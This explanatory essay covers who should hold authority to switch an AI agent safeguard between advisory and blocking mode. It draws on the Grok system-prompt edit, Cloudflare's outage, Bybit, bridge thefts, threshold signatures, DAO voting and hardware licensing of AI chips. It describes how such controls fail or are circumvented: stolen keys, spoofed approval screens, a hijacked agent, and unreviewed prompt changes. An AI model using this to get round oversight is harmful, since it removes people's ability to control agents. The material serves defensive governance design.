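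The directors may have lost because they acted badly rather than because boards are weak. WilmerHale found that they rushed the decision without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced him, testified that she had pressed the board for a fuller justification and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). The board might have kept the staff if it had spent a week making its case.

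WilmerHale also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, so the case is not direct evidence about safeguards. Still, the holder of switching authority could face the same problem on a smaller scale. The marketplace's board might tell the engineers who run the gateway to switch the safeguard to blocking mode, but the engineers might side with a founder who wants orders to keep going through. The board would then have to persuade or replace the engineers before the mode changed.

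### Succession and lost keys

OpenAI's founders had argued about succession years earlier. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, report Altman's testimony that the other founders asked Musk what would happen to the company if he died while controlling it. Musk replied that he hadn't thought about it much and might pass it to his children. Altman also said Musk wanted "total control" at the start and promised to reduce it over time. Altman doubted the promise because, in his experience, the leaders of successful startups rarely give up power.

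Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, so this is one side's account. But the founders' question applies to any safeguard that depends on one person's private key. If the key is on a laptop, that person's heirs may inherit the laptop without knowing what the key does or having any duty to use it well.

A simple remedy is to give the authority to an office rather than a person. The marketplace's rulebook can assign it to the head of operations, whoever that is. The certificate that links the holder to a signing key can expire at the end of the holder's term, so that a departing head loses the power without having to give it up. The weakness is that anyone who can hire and fire the head of operations, such as a founder, controls the authority without holding a key.

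A written succession rule has to say who holds the authority until a new head is appointed. The marketplace might let the deputy take over when the head has not answered for 24 hours, and the chair of the board after another 24. Someone other than the deputy should confirm the absence, or the deputy could take over by ignoring a phone message from the head. The rule should also state when the authority returns to the head.

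Keys need a recovery plan too. When Gerald Cotten, the founder of the Canadian cryptocurrency exchange QuadrigaCX, died in December 2018, the company said that only he could access most of its customers' money. Ontario's securities regulator later concluded that he had already lost most of the missing money through fraud. Nobody else could check, because he alone held the keys.

The marketplace could leave a sealed backup key with a law firm, or divide one among several people. Either arrangement gives a thief another way to take the authority. For example, a thief who deceived the law firm would not need the original key. If the backup worked only after the current holder had been warned and a week had passed, a holder who was still alive would have time to object. The delay would also make the backup useless in an emergency, so the deputy needs a working key of their own.

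### An edit at 3:15 in the morning

Someone else may use an authority while its holder is still in place. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. A system prompt is the instructions a company gives a model before any conversation starts. Grok then began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, that the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its existing review process.

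Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier episode in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. One edit to the prompt affected everyone who used the service, as a change to a safeguard's mode would.

xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The first promise amounts to two-person approval. The May change shows that a written policy is not enough, since xAI already had one. The running system has to refuse any change that lacks a second person's signature. The marketplace's gateway could treat the dropdown menu as a request and keep the old mode until somebody else signs.

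The administrators who maintain the gateway can still remove the check for a second signature, as can anyone else able to replace its software. VentureBeat points out that xAI did not explain how the change got past its review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new checks would stop another change from getting through the same way. Two-person approval also offers little protection when one boss can order both people to sign.

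Publishing a prompt helps outsiders notice when it changes. In July 2025, xAI changed the prompt again after further trouble with Grok's answers, and Willison (2025) could quote the new line from the public copy. But a file on GitHub doesn't prove that the running chatbot uses it. xAI could run a different prompt, and users would have to infer the difference from Grok's behaviour.

### When people rewrite a ledger

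The people who run a ledger's computers can agree to change the ledger, and they have done so openly, even though it is supposed to remove the dependence on one administrator.

In June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum ledger, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. Ethereum's developers released new software that moved the money to an account from which investors could withdraw it. Most of the network adopted the change on 20 July, less than a year after Ethereum launched. A minority kept running the old rules, which split the ledger into Ethereum and Ethereum Classic. The two ledgers have the same entries up to the split but record different owners of the money after it.

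Suppose the marketplace had recorded its head of operations as the holder of switching authority on a ledger that later split into two branches. A month after the split, the marketplace appoints a new head and records the change on only one branch, so the old head still holds the authority on the other. Both can sign a valid order to turn blocking off, and a gateway will accept orders from whichever head is named on the branch it reads.

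A newer ledger, Sui, changed its rules for a similar reason without splitting. Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* reports that in May 2025 an attacker took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. Validators, the operators whose computers approve Sui's transactions, froze most of the money before the attacker could move it. They then voted on whether to take it back. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network, left its stake out of the count, and validators representing 90.9% of the stake voted yes.

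The validators had frozen the attacker's two accounts before the vote took place. The upgrade then let a chosen address act as those accounts without the attacker's signature, but the Foundation limited this to two transactions specified in advance. The money went to a wallet held in trust for Cetus's users, which few people would object to. Validators could use the same method to act as the holder of switching authority without that holder's signature, perhaps because a court or a government told them to.

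Ledgers can also stop. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while other chains have had repeated ones. Kroehl's claim about years is therefore too pessimistic for at least one ledger. MolTrust, however, uses Base, which produced no new blocks for about half an hour in August 2025 after control passed to a standby machine that was not fully set up. A pause like that leaves old records intact, but nobody could have recorded a change of mode during it.

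### Which ledger counts when they disagree

Kroehl proposes anchoring the same record on several ledgers, so that it survives if any one of them fails or is censored, but he lists this as unfinished work. His published procedure for checking the evidence starts by reading the anchor from "any chain" and never compares the ledgers. If their anchors differ, two honest companies could follow the procedure and reach opposite conclusions about who may turn blocking off.

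The marketplace would need its own rule for disagreement. It could use three ledgers and let a change take effect once the same fingerprint appears on two of them. If that hasn't happened within 24 hours, the last undisputed holder and mode would stay in place until an arbitrator named in the rulebook decides. If a ledger splits, the marketplace would ignore both branches until the arbitrator chooses one. However, anyone who can keep entries off two of the ledgers can stall every change.

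A second ledger also adds less protection if it shares a weakness with the first. Base posts its transactions to Ethereum, so serious trouble on Ethereum could affect both. The marketplace might also write all three entries from the same server with the same key. A thief who took that key could put the same false entry on every ledger, and comparing them would not reveal it.

A permanent record of who held the authority contains personal data, which European law lets people have erased in some circumstances. For the companies listed in his records, Kroehl's solution is to anchor a version of each identity that nobody can link to its owner without a secret key, and to destroy the key when the owner has a right to erasure. Doing the same for switching authority could destroy evidence the marketplace wanted to keep. If it destroyed the key for a former head of operations in March, it could not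 use the ledger in April to prove that she had turned blocking off. It should therefore keep the key at least until the deadline for legal claims has passed.

### How to catch a changed record

A simpler public record than a blockchain may be enough for the marketplace. Web browsers rely on one called Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google designed after an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 2011. Certificate authorities confirm which cryptographic key belongs to which website. The intruder issued false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. With Certificate Transparency, certificates go into public logs that anyone can search. A log's operator can add entries, but outsiders can detect any attempt to alter or remove one.

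The logs use a hash tree, which combines the fingerprints of many records into one. Suppose the marketplace logs four decisions:

| Record | Decision | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The head of operations holds switching authority | 214 |
| 2 | The deputy takes over after 24 hours' confirmed absence | 587 |
| 3 | The spending cap moves to blocking on 14 September | 902 |
| 4 | The rule on "unusual" orders stays advisory | 346 |

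A toy rule shows how the tree works. It combines two fingerprints by multiplying the first by 7 and the second by 13, adding the results and keeping the last three digits. Records 1 and 2 have the fingerprints 214 and 587. Since 7 × 214 + 13 × 587 = 9,129, their combined fingerprint is 129. Records 3 and 4 give 812. Combining 129 with 812 gives 459, the "root" of the tree, which the marketplace publishes.

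In October, the $310,000 order goes through even though the cap should have blocked it. To escape blame, the marketplace rewrites record 3 to say that the cap "stays advisory". The new text has a different fingerprint, say 655, which changes the right half of the tree from 812 to 083 and the root from 459 to 982. Anyone who kept the old root, 459, can tell that the log has changed.

The manufacturer can check record 3 without seeing the rest of the log. It computes 902 from the record's text, combines that with 346 to get 812, and combines 129 with 812 to get 459. It needs only two extra numbers, 346 and 129. For a log of a million records, it would need about twenty.

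The marketplace can also add records without changing the old ones. If a fifth record has the fingerprint 120, combining 459 with 120 gives a new root of 773. A company that kept 459 can repeat that one calculation to confirm that the first four records have not changed.

The toy rule is easy to cheat because many texts share each three-digit fingerprint. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, whose results have up to 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same result.

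A dishonest marketplace could still keep two logs, and show the root 459 to the manufacturer and 982 to the supplier. Each company would find its own copy consistent. Independent witnesses can prevent this by signing a new root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. If both companies insist on a signature from the same honest witness, the marketplace can't satisfy them with different logs. A company that joins in the fifth year still has to get its first trustworthy root from somebody, and Kroehl lists how to provide one as an open question for his design.

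The method is sensitive enough to catch accidents. In 2021, a single bit flipped in a certificate log run by the company DigiCert, and the log's records no longer matched its published root. DigiCert could not repair the log, so the log had to stop accepting certificates. Websites kept working because their certificates were also in other logs.

Certificate Transparency works well because browsers enforce logging. Since 2018, Chrome has refused new public certificates without proof of logging. The marketplace's gateway could apply the same rule to mode changes, so that an administrator couldn't secretly switch it to "advisory" from the dropdown. But the witnesses check only that the log is consistent, so the gateway would still accept a properly logged change signed with a stolen key.

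### One bad file on every machine

Even if everyone agrees on who holds the authority and which mode the holder chose, a service still has to apply that choice to each order. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks and unwanted bots, much as the marketplace's gateway filters orders. On 18 November 2025, a fault in Cloudflare's bot detection cut off large parts of the web for about three hours.

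Cloudflare (2025) traced the fault to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change made a routine query return duplicate rows, which went into a file of traits that the bot-detection model uses to score each visitor. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it over the limit of 200 in the software that read it. Cloudflare sends this file to its whole network every few minutes to respond quickly to new attacks, so the bad version also spread quickly.

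The effect depended on which version of Cloudflare's traffic software a customer used. The newer version crashed and gave visitors an error page. The older one kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away large numbers of people. Customers on the older version who didn't use the score in their rules noticed nothing. One file had produced two kinds of wrong refusal, and nobody had decided in either case that the system should fail closed.

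Most customers also could not log in to change their settings, because the login page depended on Cloudflare's own test for telling humans from bots, which was down. The marketplace should therefore make sure that changing its safeguard's mode does not depend on the safeguard itself.

Engineers at first suspected an attack. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so the network recovered or failed again every five minutes, depending on where the query ran. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time. The engineers stopped the bad files from spreading and restored an earlier version. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and everything was normal by 17:06.

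Running several copies of the gateway would not by itself prevent this. Cloudflare already had machines all over the world, but they all received the same file. Sending each change to one gateway an hour before the others would help more, as would running two versions of the software written by different teams. However, the delay would give an attacker an extra hour before a new rule reaches every gateway.

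Each gateway should also store the last valid mode. When a new instruction arrives, the gateway checks the signature, the sequence number and the format, and keeps the stored mode if any check fails. Cloudflare's engineers did something similar by hand when they restored the earlier file. However, an attacker can exploit a stored mode by cutting a gateway off from the network, so that it stays in advisory mode after the marketplace turns on blocking. The stored mode should therefore expire, perhaps after an hour.

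After that, the gateway needs a default for each kind of action, since a single choice between fail-open and fail-closed would be wrong for many of them:

| Action while the evaluator is down | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a price | Proceed | A mistake costs almost nothing |
| Reordering a usual part for under $5,000 | Proceed, then review | A stopped production line would probably cost more |
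| Paying a new supplier | Refuse | The buyer may never recover the money |
| Cancelling an order | Proceed | A refusal could prevent the agent from limiting a loss |

An attacker who disabled the evaluator could send a stream of $4,900 orders, so each company also needs a limit on its total spending during an outage. A hijacked agent could do damage by cancelling good orders, so cancellations need a limit too. The gateway can enforce these limits by itself because they need only arithmetic. It could also refuse the $310,000 order by comparing the price with a stored copy of the manufacturer's authorisation, but it could not find out whether the manufacturer had revoked that authorisation ten minutes earlier.

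People will also work around a safeguard that is down. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for companies that had bypassed Cloudflare during its outage, including who approved the emergency routing changes and whether anyone planned to undo them. A supplier that accepts orders by email while the gateway is down has put its safeguard into advisory mode without telling anybody. If nobody closes that route, forbidden orders can still go by email once the gateway is back.

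Cloudflare said it would treat its own configuration files with the same suspicion as files from users, and add more switches for turning off features across its network. ThousandEyes, which monitors internet outages, notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December. Cloudflare traced it to an existing switch of that kind, which engineers had used for the first time on a particular type of rule. A fallback needs regular tests, including tests of the switch itself.

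A service can also end because its owner runs out of money. MolTrust's verdicts are designed so that anyone with the published data can recompute them, so another organisation could take over the checking. But one organisation still runs the registry behind them, and Kroehl treats who should fund and manage the infrastructure as a separate, unsolved problem.

### Charters, contracts, trusts and statutes

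A ledger can preserve the name of the person who holds the authority, but an engineer could still ignore that person. If the authority also rests on a legal document, a court can order the engineer to obey.

A company's charter can specify who appoints the holder of the authority, and it remains in force when directors leave, though the company's owners can usually amend it. A contract can also bind parties outside the company. The marketplace's terms could make a change of mode valid only if it is logged, name the holder's successor and set the compensation for breaking the rule. Those terms would bind all forty companies, but a stranger harmed by an agent's mistake normally could not enforce them.

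In a trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of other people. If a trustee dies or refuses to act, a court can appoint another, so a trust is well suited to holding a backup key or shares that carry the right to appoint the holder. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a version of this, and its trustees can choose a majority of the company's directors. However, Anthropic has said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. A statute is harder for a company to change and binds people who never signed an agreement, but a legislature may take years to pass one and can later repeal it.

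OpenAI's 2025 restructuring combined several of these arrangements. Under an agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI's nonprofit keeps control of the new company for as long as it holds a special class of stock. Mondaq lists related commitments to Delaware, including the nonprofit's exclusive right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and advance notice to the state's attorney general of major governance changes. None of this depends on a particular person, because successors to the directors and attorneys general will have the same rights.

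Even Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan. But Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Better drafting would not answer his objection, which is about whether the nonprofit uses its control. If nobody exercises a right for years, it may become hard to exercise because staff have forgotten it exists.

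Legal documents also take time to enforce, and courts rarely force people to keep working for an employer. If the marketplace's engineers ignored the head of operations, she could use the log to prove that she held the authority and that they had seen her instruction. A judge might agree within weeks, but the $310,000 order would already have gone through unless the gateway itself had checked her signature and acted on it.

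A durable record proves who held the authority, but it does not make anyone obey. In November 2023, everybody at OpenAI knew who the directors were and how they had voted, so recording the vote on several ledgers would not have stopped employees from signing the letter that called for the board to resign.

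## Can the authority be split among several independent holders?

A gateway that checks a signature before changing the safeguard's mode can also require several signatures. Under threshold approval, or m-of-n, a decision takes effect only when m of n named holders approve it. If m is less than n, the others can still act when one holder dies, loses a key or takes a bribe.

### Three signatures out of five

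Suppose five people share switching authority over the marketplace's safeguard, and any three of them together can use it. Each generates a signing key on their own device and gives the marketplace only the public half. The gateway stores the five public keys and the threshold of three.

To put the spending cap into blocking mode, somebody drafts an instruction that names the rule, the new mode, the starting time and a sequence number. Each holder who agrees signs that exact text. The gateway checks that the signatures match the text and come from three different keys on its list. It also checks that the sequence number follows the last one used, so nobody can reuse an old approval. The gateway changes the mode only if all these checks pass, so two signatures are not enough.

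The holders replace a colleague in the same way, by signing a new list of keys. This is the most dangerous thing they can sign, because an attacker who controlled three of the five keys for an afternoon could replace the other two and keep the authority for good. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) catalogues 72 attacks and near misses on cross-chain bridges, which release tokens on one ledger in response to events on another. In four of the seven thefts with known timing, the attackers emptied the bridge within an hour of a privileged change, such as a new owner or a new set of signers. When the marketplace's gateway receives a new list, it could immediately warn all five current holders and wait 48 hours before accepting it.

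Holders who lose their seats may also be slow to leave. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 DAOs, organisations whose members vote on changes to software that runs on a ledger. Two of them elect councils that control a shared wallet. After an election, the old council has to transfer the wallet to the new one, so members who refused to leave could keep control of it. In other DAOs, a program makes the transfer.

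### One key that nobody holds

The five could instead hold pieces of a single key. In a toy version, the key is 40, hidden in the curve 40 + 7x + 2x², which equals 40 when x is 0. Each holder gets the height of the curve at one point:

| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 49 | 62 | 79 | 100 | 125 |

Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can recover the key. Holders 1, 2 and 3 compute 3 × 49 − 3 × 62 + 79 = 40. Two holders together learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key, some curve passes through their two points.

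Rebuilding the key puts it on somebody's computer, where a thief could copy it. A threshold signature avoids this by letting the holders sign without rebuilding the key. Suppose that signing a message with the fingerprint 5 means multiplying the key, 40, by 5, so the correct signature is 200. Holder 1 sends 3 × 49 × 5 = 735, holder 2 sends −3 × 62 × 5 = −930 and holder 3 sends 79 × 5 = 395. These add up to 200. In this simplified example anyone could divide 200 by 5 to find the key, so real systems use an operation that nobody knows a practical way to reverse. The holders can also create the key jointly, so that no single person ever sees it.

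For the marketplace, five separate keys are probably better than one shared key, because the log then shows which three people turned blocking off. A threshold signature normally looks the same whoever produced it. Separate keys also make it easier to remove people, since the gateway deletes a key from its list. Holders of a shared key can issue themselves new shares without changing the public key, but three former holders who had kept their old shares could still combine them to sign. A shared key makes more sense for a device that can check only one public key.

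### Misuse against paralysis

Suppose an attacker must capture three of the five holders, and each holder independently has a 5% chance of being captured in a given year. There are ten possible trios, so the chance that exactly three holders are captured is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Adding the cases where four or five are captured brings the total to about 0.116%. A single holder would have a 5% chance of being captured, so sharing the authority cuts the risk by a factor of about 43.

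Holders can also be ill, asleep or on a plane. If each is unavailable 10% of the time, the group lacks three working members about 0.86% of the time, compared with 10% for a single holder. Three-of-five is therefore better than one person on both counts. Changing the threshold reduces one risk and increases the other:

| Signatures needed | Chance of misuse | Chance the group cannot act | Chance of misuse with a 2% common fault |
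|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% | 24.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 4.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% | 2.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% | 2.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% | 2.0% |

The last column adds a 2% chance of a common-cause failure, a single fault that compromises every holder at once. For three-of-five, the risk of misuse becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00116, or about 2.1%, roughly eighteen times the risk without such a fault. Raising the threshold to four then cuts that risk by only about 0.1 percentage points, while leaving the group unable to act about 8% of the time.

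Adding holders doesn't help with a common fault either. If holders are independent, a five-of-nine rule has a 0.003% chance of misuse and a 0.09% chance of paralysis, both lower than under three-of-five. But a 2% chance of a common fault brings the chance of misuse back to 2.0%, so removing a shared weakness helps more than adding four holders.

An attacker who profits from advisory mode may instead want to stop the group from turning on blocking. That takes three captured holders under a three-of-five rule but only two under four-of-five, and the chance of capturing at least two is 2.3%. Ahmadvand and colleagues give their best score only to bridges that require at least two-thirds of the signers, which means four in a group of five. That makes sense for a vault, where refusing to release money is usually safe, but a safeguard stuck in advisory mode is not safe in the same way because it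 can't block harmful actions.

### One fault that reaches everyone

The number of signatures a system requires is a poor measure of how many people an attacker has to defeat. Ronin, a bridge used by an online game, required five of nine signatures. In March 2022 an attacker obtained five keys and took about $624 million. Ahmadvand and colleagues note that the bridge's program worked as designed. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine signing computers, and another organisation, Axie DAO, had let Sky Mavis sign for a fifth, so an attacker who broke into Sky Mavis could get all five signatures. The catalogue has eleven thefts in which attackers took enough keys to approve a release, with total losses of $1.095 billion. A list of attacks can't show how often shared control worked, and Ahmadvand and colleagues work for the Monad Foundation, which supports a ledger that relies on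 such bridges.

Separate people with secure keys can still approve the wrong thing. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that required several people to approve transfers from its reserves. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) explains that the thieves had first compromised the company that supplied the approval software. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer, but their signatures gave the thieves control of the wallet without anyone having to break the cryptography.

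According to *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), auditors had examined the program that held the money but not the screen where people approved transfers. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) blames weak checks on outside suppliers and the lack of an independent way to verify a transaction before signing it. A fourth or fifth signer shown the same false screen would probably have signed too.

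European payment rules deal with a similar risk by tying a customer's approval code to a particular amount and payee, so the code fails if either changes. The marketplace could go further because its instruction is short enough to read aloud. Each holder could check it on a device from a different maker and compare it with the other holders by phone. Bybit's signers had a harder job because complicated transactions are difficult to check by eye.

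Holders can also fail together if they rely on the same evidence. In seven of the bridge attacks, the signers' software received a false report of what had happened on the other ledger. Similarly, if somebody tampers with the marketplace's own dashboard so that it shows all five holders that false alarms have fallen below 1%, five honest people will turn on blocking too early. At least two of them should draw their own samples from the raw verdicts.

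### How the internet protects its root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. Digital signatures protect its answers from forgery, and a single root key authenticates the keys below it. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps copies of the root key in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, in California and Virginia. Four times a year, people meet at one of the sites to use it.

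Each person has a narrow role. An administrator follows a published script, and a witness records any departure from it. Two other staff members open the safes, one of which holds the devices and the other the smart cards that activate them. The cards are in deposit boxes, and outside volunteers called crypto officers hold the physical keys to those boxes. Each site has seven crypto officers, and at least three must take part. Seven more volunteers hold pieces of the secret that protects the backups, and restoring a backup takes five of them.

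Each device holds the whole root key, unlike the toy example, where the key is split. The volunteers share the power to switch the device on. A thief who steals an officer's key gains very little, because it only opens a small box inside a guarded building.

ICANN chooses the officers from applicants and publishes their names. It excludes its own employees and those of Verisign, which maintains the DNS root and requests the signatures. Before the device signs anything, a Verisign representative reads out the fingerprint of the company's request, and the people in the room compare it with the one on screen. Bybit's signers had no equivalent check. ICANN also streams the ceremony live and publishes the logs, so anyone can look for mistakes afterwards.

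ICANN's key-signing ceremony can still fail. In February 2020, a safe would not open, and the ceremony waited four days while a locksmith drilled it. Two months later, the pandemic kept most officers at home. Some sent their keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video, and the group signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three. The signatures stayed valid, but for one day the staff physically held everything needed to sign. ICANN also runs both sites, and a single American court order could apply to both.

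The marketplace could also follow a script, bring in witnesses and have the fingerprint read aloud when it makes a planned change that allows a rule to block actions. It could not wait for such a meeting during an attack, so it would need a faster procedure for emergencies.

### Many voters, few holders

Giving the authority to a large electorate might avoid the need to choose five people to hold it. Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) have tried this for over a decade, sometimes with billions of dollars at stake. Most give one vote to each token, so people can buy votes.

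Pahari and colleagues selected 48 active public DAOs with large treasuries on the Ethereum ledger. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. Thirty-six of the 48 required voters to register, and on average only 21% of those DAOs' outstanding tokens were registered. Even fewer tokens are used to vote. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) cites an earlier finding that turnout is typically only about 5% of circulating tokens. At that turnout, someone who buys slightly more than 5% of the tokens can outvote everyone else.

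The votes are concentrated too. The largest voter in each decision at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, cast 46% of the votes on average between September 2020 and April 2022, although concentration declined over that period, according to *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025). *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of DAOs, reports that voters with more than 5% of the vote on a proposal control 76.2% of the voting power.

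Members can lend their votes to a delegate, which helps people who are too busy to follow every proposal. But Messias and Ide (2025) point out in *Fairness in Token Delegation* that a popular website for choosing delegates ranks them by voting power by default, so delegates who are already powerful attract more votes. They also found that delegates' records often do not match the priorities of the people who chose them.

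Rules against buying votes can concentrate power in another way. Some DAOs make voters lock up their tokens for as long as four years. Pahari and colleagues found no vote-buying attacks of this type on the DAOs with lock-ups. But many holders gave their tokens to intermediaries that lock up the tokens for them and keep the votes. In three DAOs, a single intermediary controls between 53% and 65% of the voting power, enough to decide a vote even though thousands of people own the tokens.

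Ledgers also identify wallets rather than people. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that people affected by an AI agent contribute credits for or against letting it run. To reward broad support over wealth, the rule adds the square roots of each side's contributions and squares the sum. Five supporters who give 4 credits each score (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 scores 36, so the agent runs.

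If the opponent could pose as nine people giving 4 credits each, the score would be (9 × 2)² = 324, and the agent would stop. Chandra and colleagues avoid this by assuming someone else has verified each person's identity. *Concave is the New Linear* argues that false identities defeat such rules in DAOs, where anyone can open more wallets. A cap on each voter's weight has the same weakness.

The marketplace's forty companies are already known, so each can have one vote without the risk of false wallets. The marketplace should still check who owns them, because a group that owned twenty-one of them would have a majority.

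### Chips that need several permissions

Some researchers want to divide authority over the hardware that trains and runs AI models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. The second processor could block large jobs that lack a valid licence. The power to set its rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states".

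With a multi-party licence, a company would submit a description of a training run, and each licence-holder who approved would sign it. The chip would check the signatures and start only if there were enough. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes licences that chips can check offline among the tools for a worldwide pause in training.

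Several parties could also share control of a model's weights. The developer would encrypt the weights, and the parties would hold shares of the decryption key. To load the model, three of five parties would each supply a partial result, much as with the threshold signature. Once the weights were decrypted, however, anyone with access to the machine's memory could copy them, and the parties could not take them back. Petrie and colleagues' design addresses this by letting only approved devices decrypt the weights and, if necessary, requiring particular safeguards to be in place. The parties could then require a safeguard to be in blocking mode before the model loads.

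Chandra and colleagues would also use a licence, with a limit on computing and an expiry date. They point out that the governing authority is whoever holds the signing key the chip trusts. As possible holders, they mention a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholder representatives, a set number of whom must agree. If one official holds the key, that official decides whether a vote to stop an agent takes effect, even if thousands of people took part in it. The same applies to whoever signs software updates. In Petrie and colleagues' design, chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working, so that signer could change who can sign the licences.

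When the holders cannot act, the marketplace's safeguard stays in its current mode, but chips that depend on expiring licences stop working. If five holders renewed a licence every three months and had only one chance each time, the 0.86% chance of paralysis at each renewal would add up to about 29% over ten years. Giving the holders several weeks for each renewal would reduce the danger from illness and travel, but not from deliberate refusal. If renewal needed approval from four of five states, any two could shut down everyone's chips by withholding it.

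None of this is close to working. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses twenty hardware mechanisms and puts multi-party approval of training runs in the least mature category, "speculative", with no prototype. Open questions include who selects the signatories, how to manage their keys and what to do when one doesn't answer. Researchers have suggested requiring several countries to agree before anyone can remotely disable chips, but Ansari reports that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. The main objection is that many states would not accept a switch that a rival could control. Ansari cites estimates that on-chip metering, a related technology, would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would take another four years to spread.

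### Who should have a seat

Allen and colleagues list possible participants in the governance of AI development, including users, technical contributors, safety researchers, investors and affected communities, but leave open who should have a say and how much. When choosing who holds authority over a safeguard, it helps to consider who loses from each kind of error. If every holder suffers from wrong refusals and none suffers from missed harms, the group will tend to prefer advisory mode, even if its members are independent of one another.

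Operators should have a seat because they know when a refusal is mistaken and suffer the consequences, but they should not have a majority, since they also want their own agents left alone. Outsiders bear the harm from an agent's actions but may not know about it until afterwards. The customer who lost a place on a gym's waiting list, for example, could not realistically have stood for election beforehand. A consumer association could nominate someone to represent such people, but it would have to guess what they want.

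Auditors can understand the error rates better than anyone else on the panel, but their next contract may depend on the company they audit. A government seat would be excessive for a cap on orders of machine parts but makes much more sense for a model that could attack another country's networks. Even then, two agencies of the same government should count as one holder.

No appointer should fill enough seats to reach the threshold. Under a three-of-five rule, the marketplace could appoint at most two holders. It also shouldn't be able to dismiss the others, because holders it can dismiss may vote as if it had appointed them. Fixed terms that end in different years would help. Candidates for elected seats also need some screening. The two DAO councils that Pahari and colleagues describe have seven members who serve six months, and anyone can stand without vetting.

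A table of dependencies makes hidden connections easier to find. The marketplace might begin with these five:

| Holder | Who appoints them | Who pays them | Approval software | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of operations | Marketplace | Marketplace | Company A | Germany |
| Buyers' representative | The forty companies | A buyer | Company A | Germany |
| Suppliers' representative | Suppliers | A supplier | Company B | Poland |
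| Auditor | Marketplace | Marketplace | Company A | Germany |
| Public representative | Consumer association | The association | Company C | Netherlands |

The marketplace appoints and pays two holders, one fewer than the threshold of three. But an attacker who compromised Company A's software could deceive three holders, and a German court could order three to act. If the auditor came from Austria and used Company B's software, nothing in the table would connect more than two holders. The forty companies could also choose the auditor and pay the fee through a small levy on trades, so that the marketplace would appoint and pay only one holder.

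Requiring approval from four of the five holders makes shared dependencies riskier, because any two holders can block every change. An outage at a supplier that two of them use would be enough to stop the group from approving anything.

Somebody outside the group has to check the entries, because Ahmadvand and colleagues warn that an operator may falsely claim that its signers are independent. They attribute 29 of the 72 bridge incidents to bridge setup rather than faulty code. In 21 of the 29, public data from before the attack showed the weakness. In the other eight, the weakness was off the ledger, where outsiders could not see it. An inspector therefore needs to see employment contracts, cloud accounts and devices, as well as the public list of keys.

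A drill could test whether the holders check an instruction against the notice they received before signing it. Once or twice a year, an outside tester could send them an instruction that differs from the notice, for example by turning blocking off instead of on. The instruction would carry an old sequence number, so the gateway would reject it even if they signed it. If three holders signed it, the drill would show that an attacker could have changed the mode.

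## Can published conditions replace a decision-maker?

One screen showing false information can mislead all five key holders, and one court can order several of them to sign. Instead of relying on key holders, the marketplace could publish a set of conditions and have its safeguard start blocking once all of them are met, whether or not anyone in charge wants it to. Stock exchanges have had rules of this kind since 1988.

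### Stopping a stock market by rule

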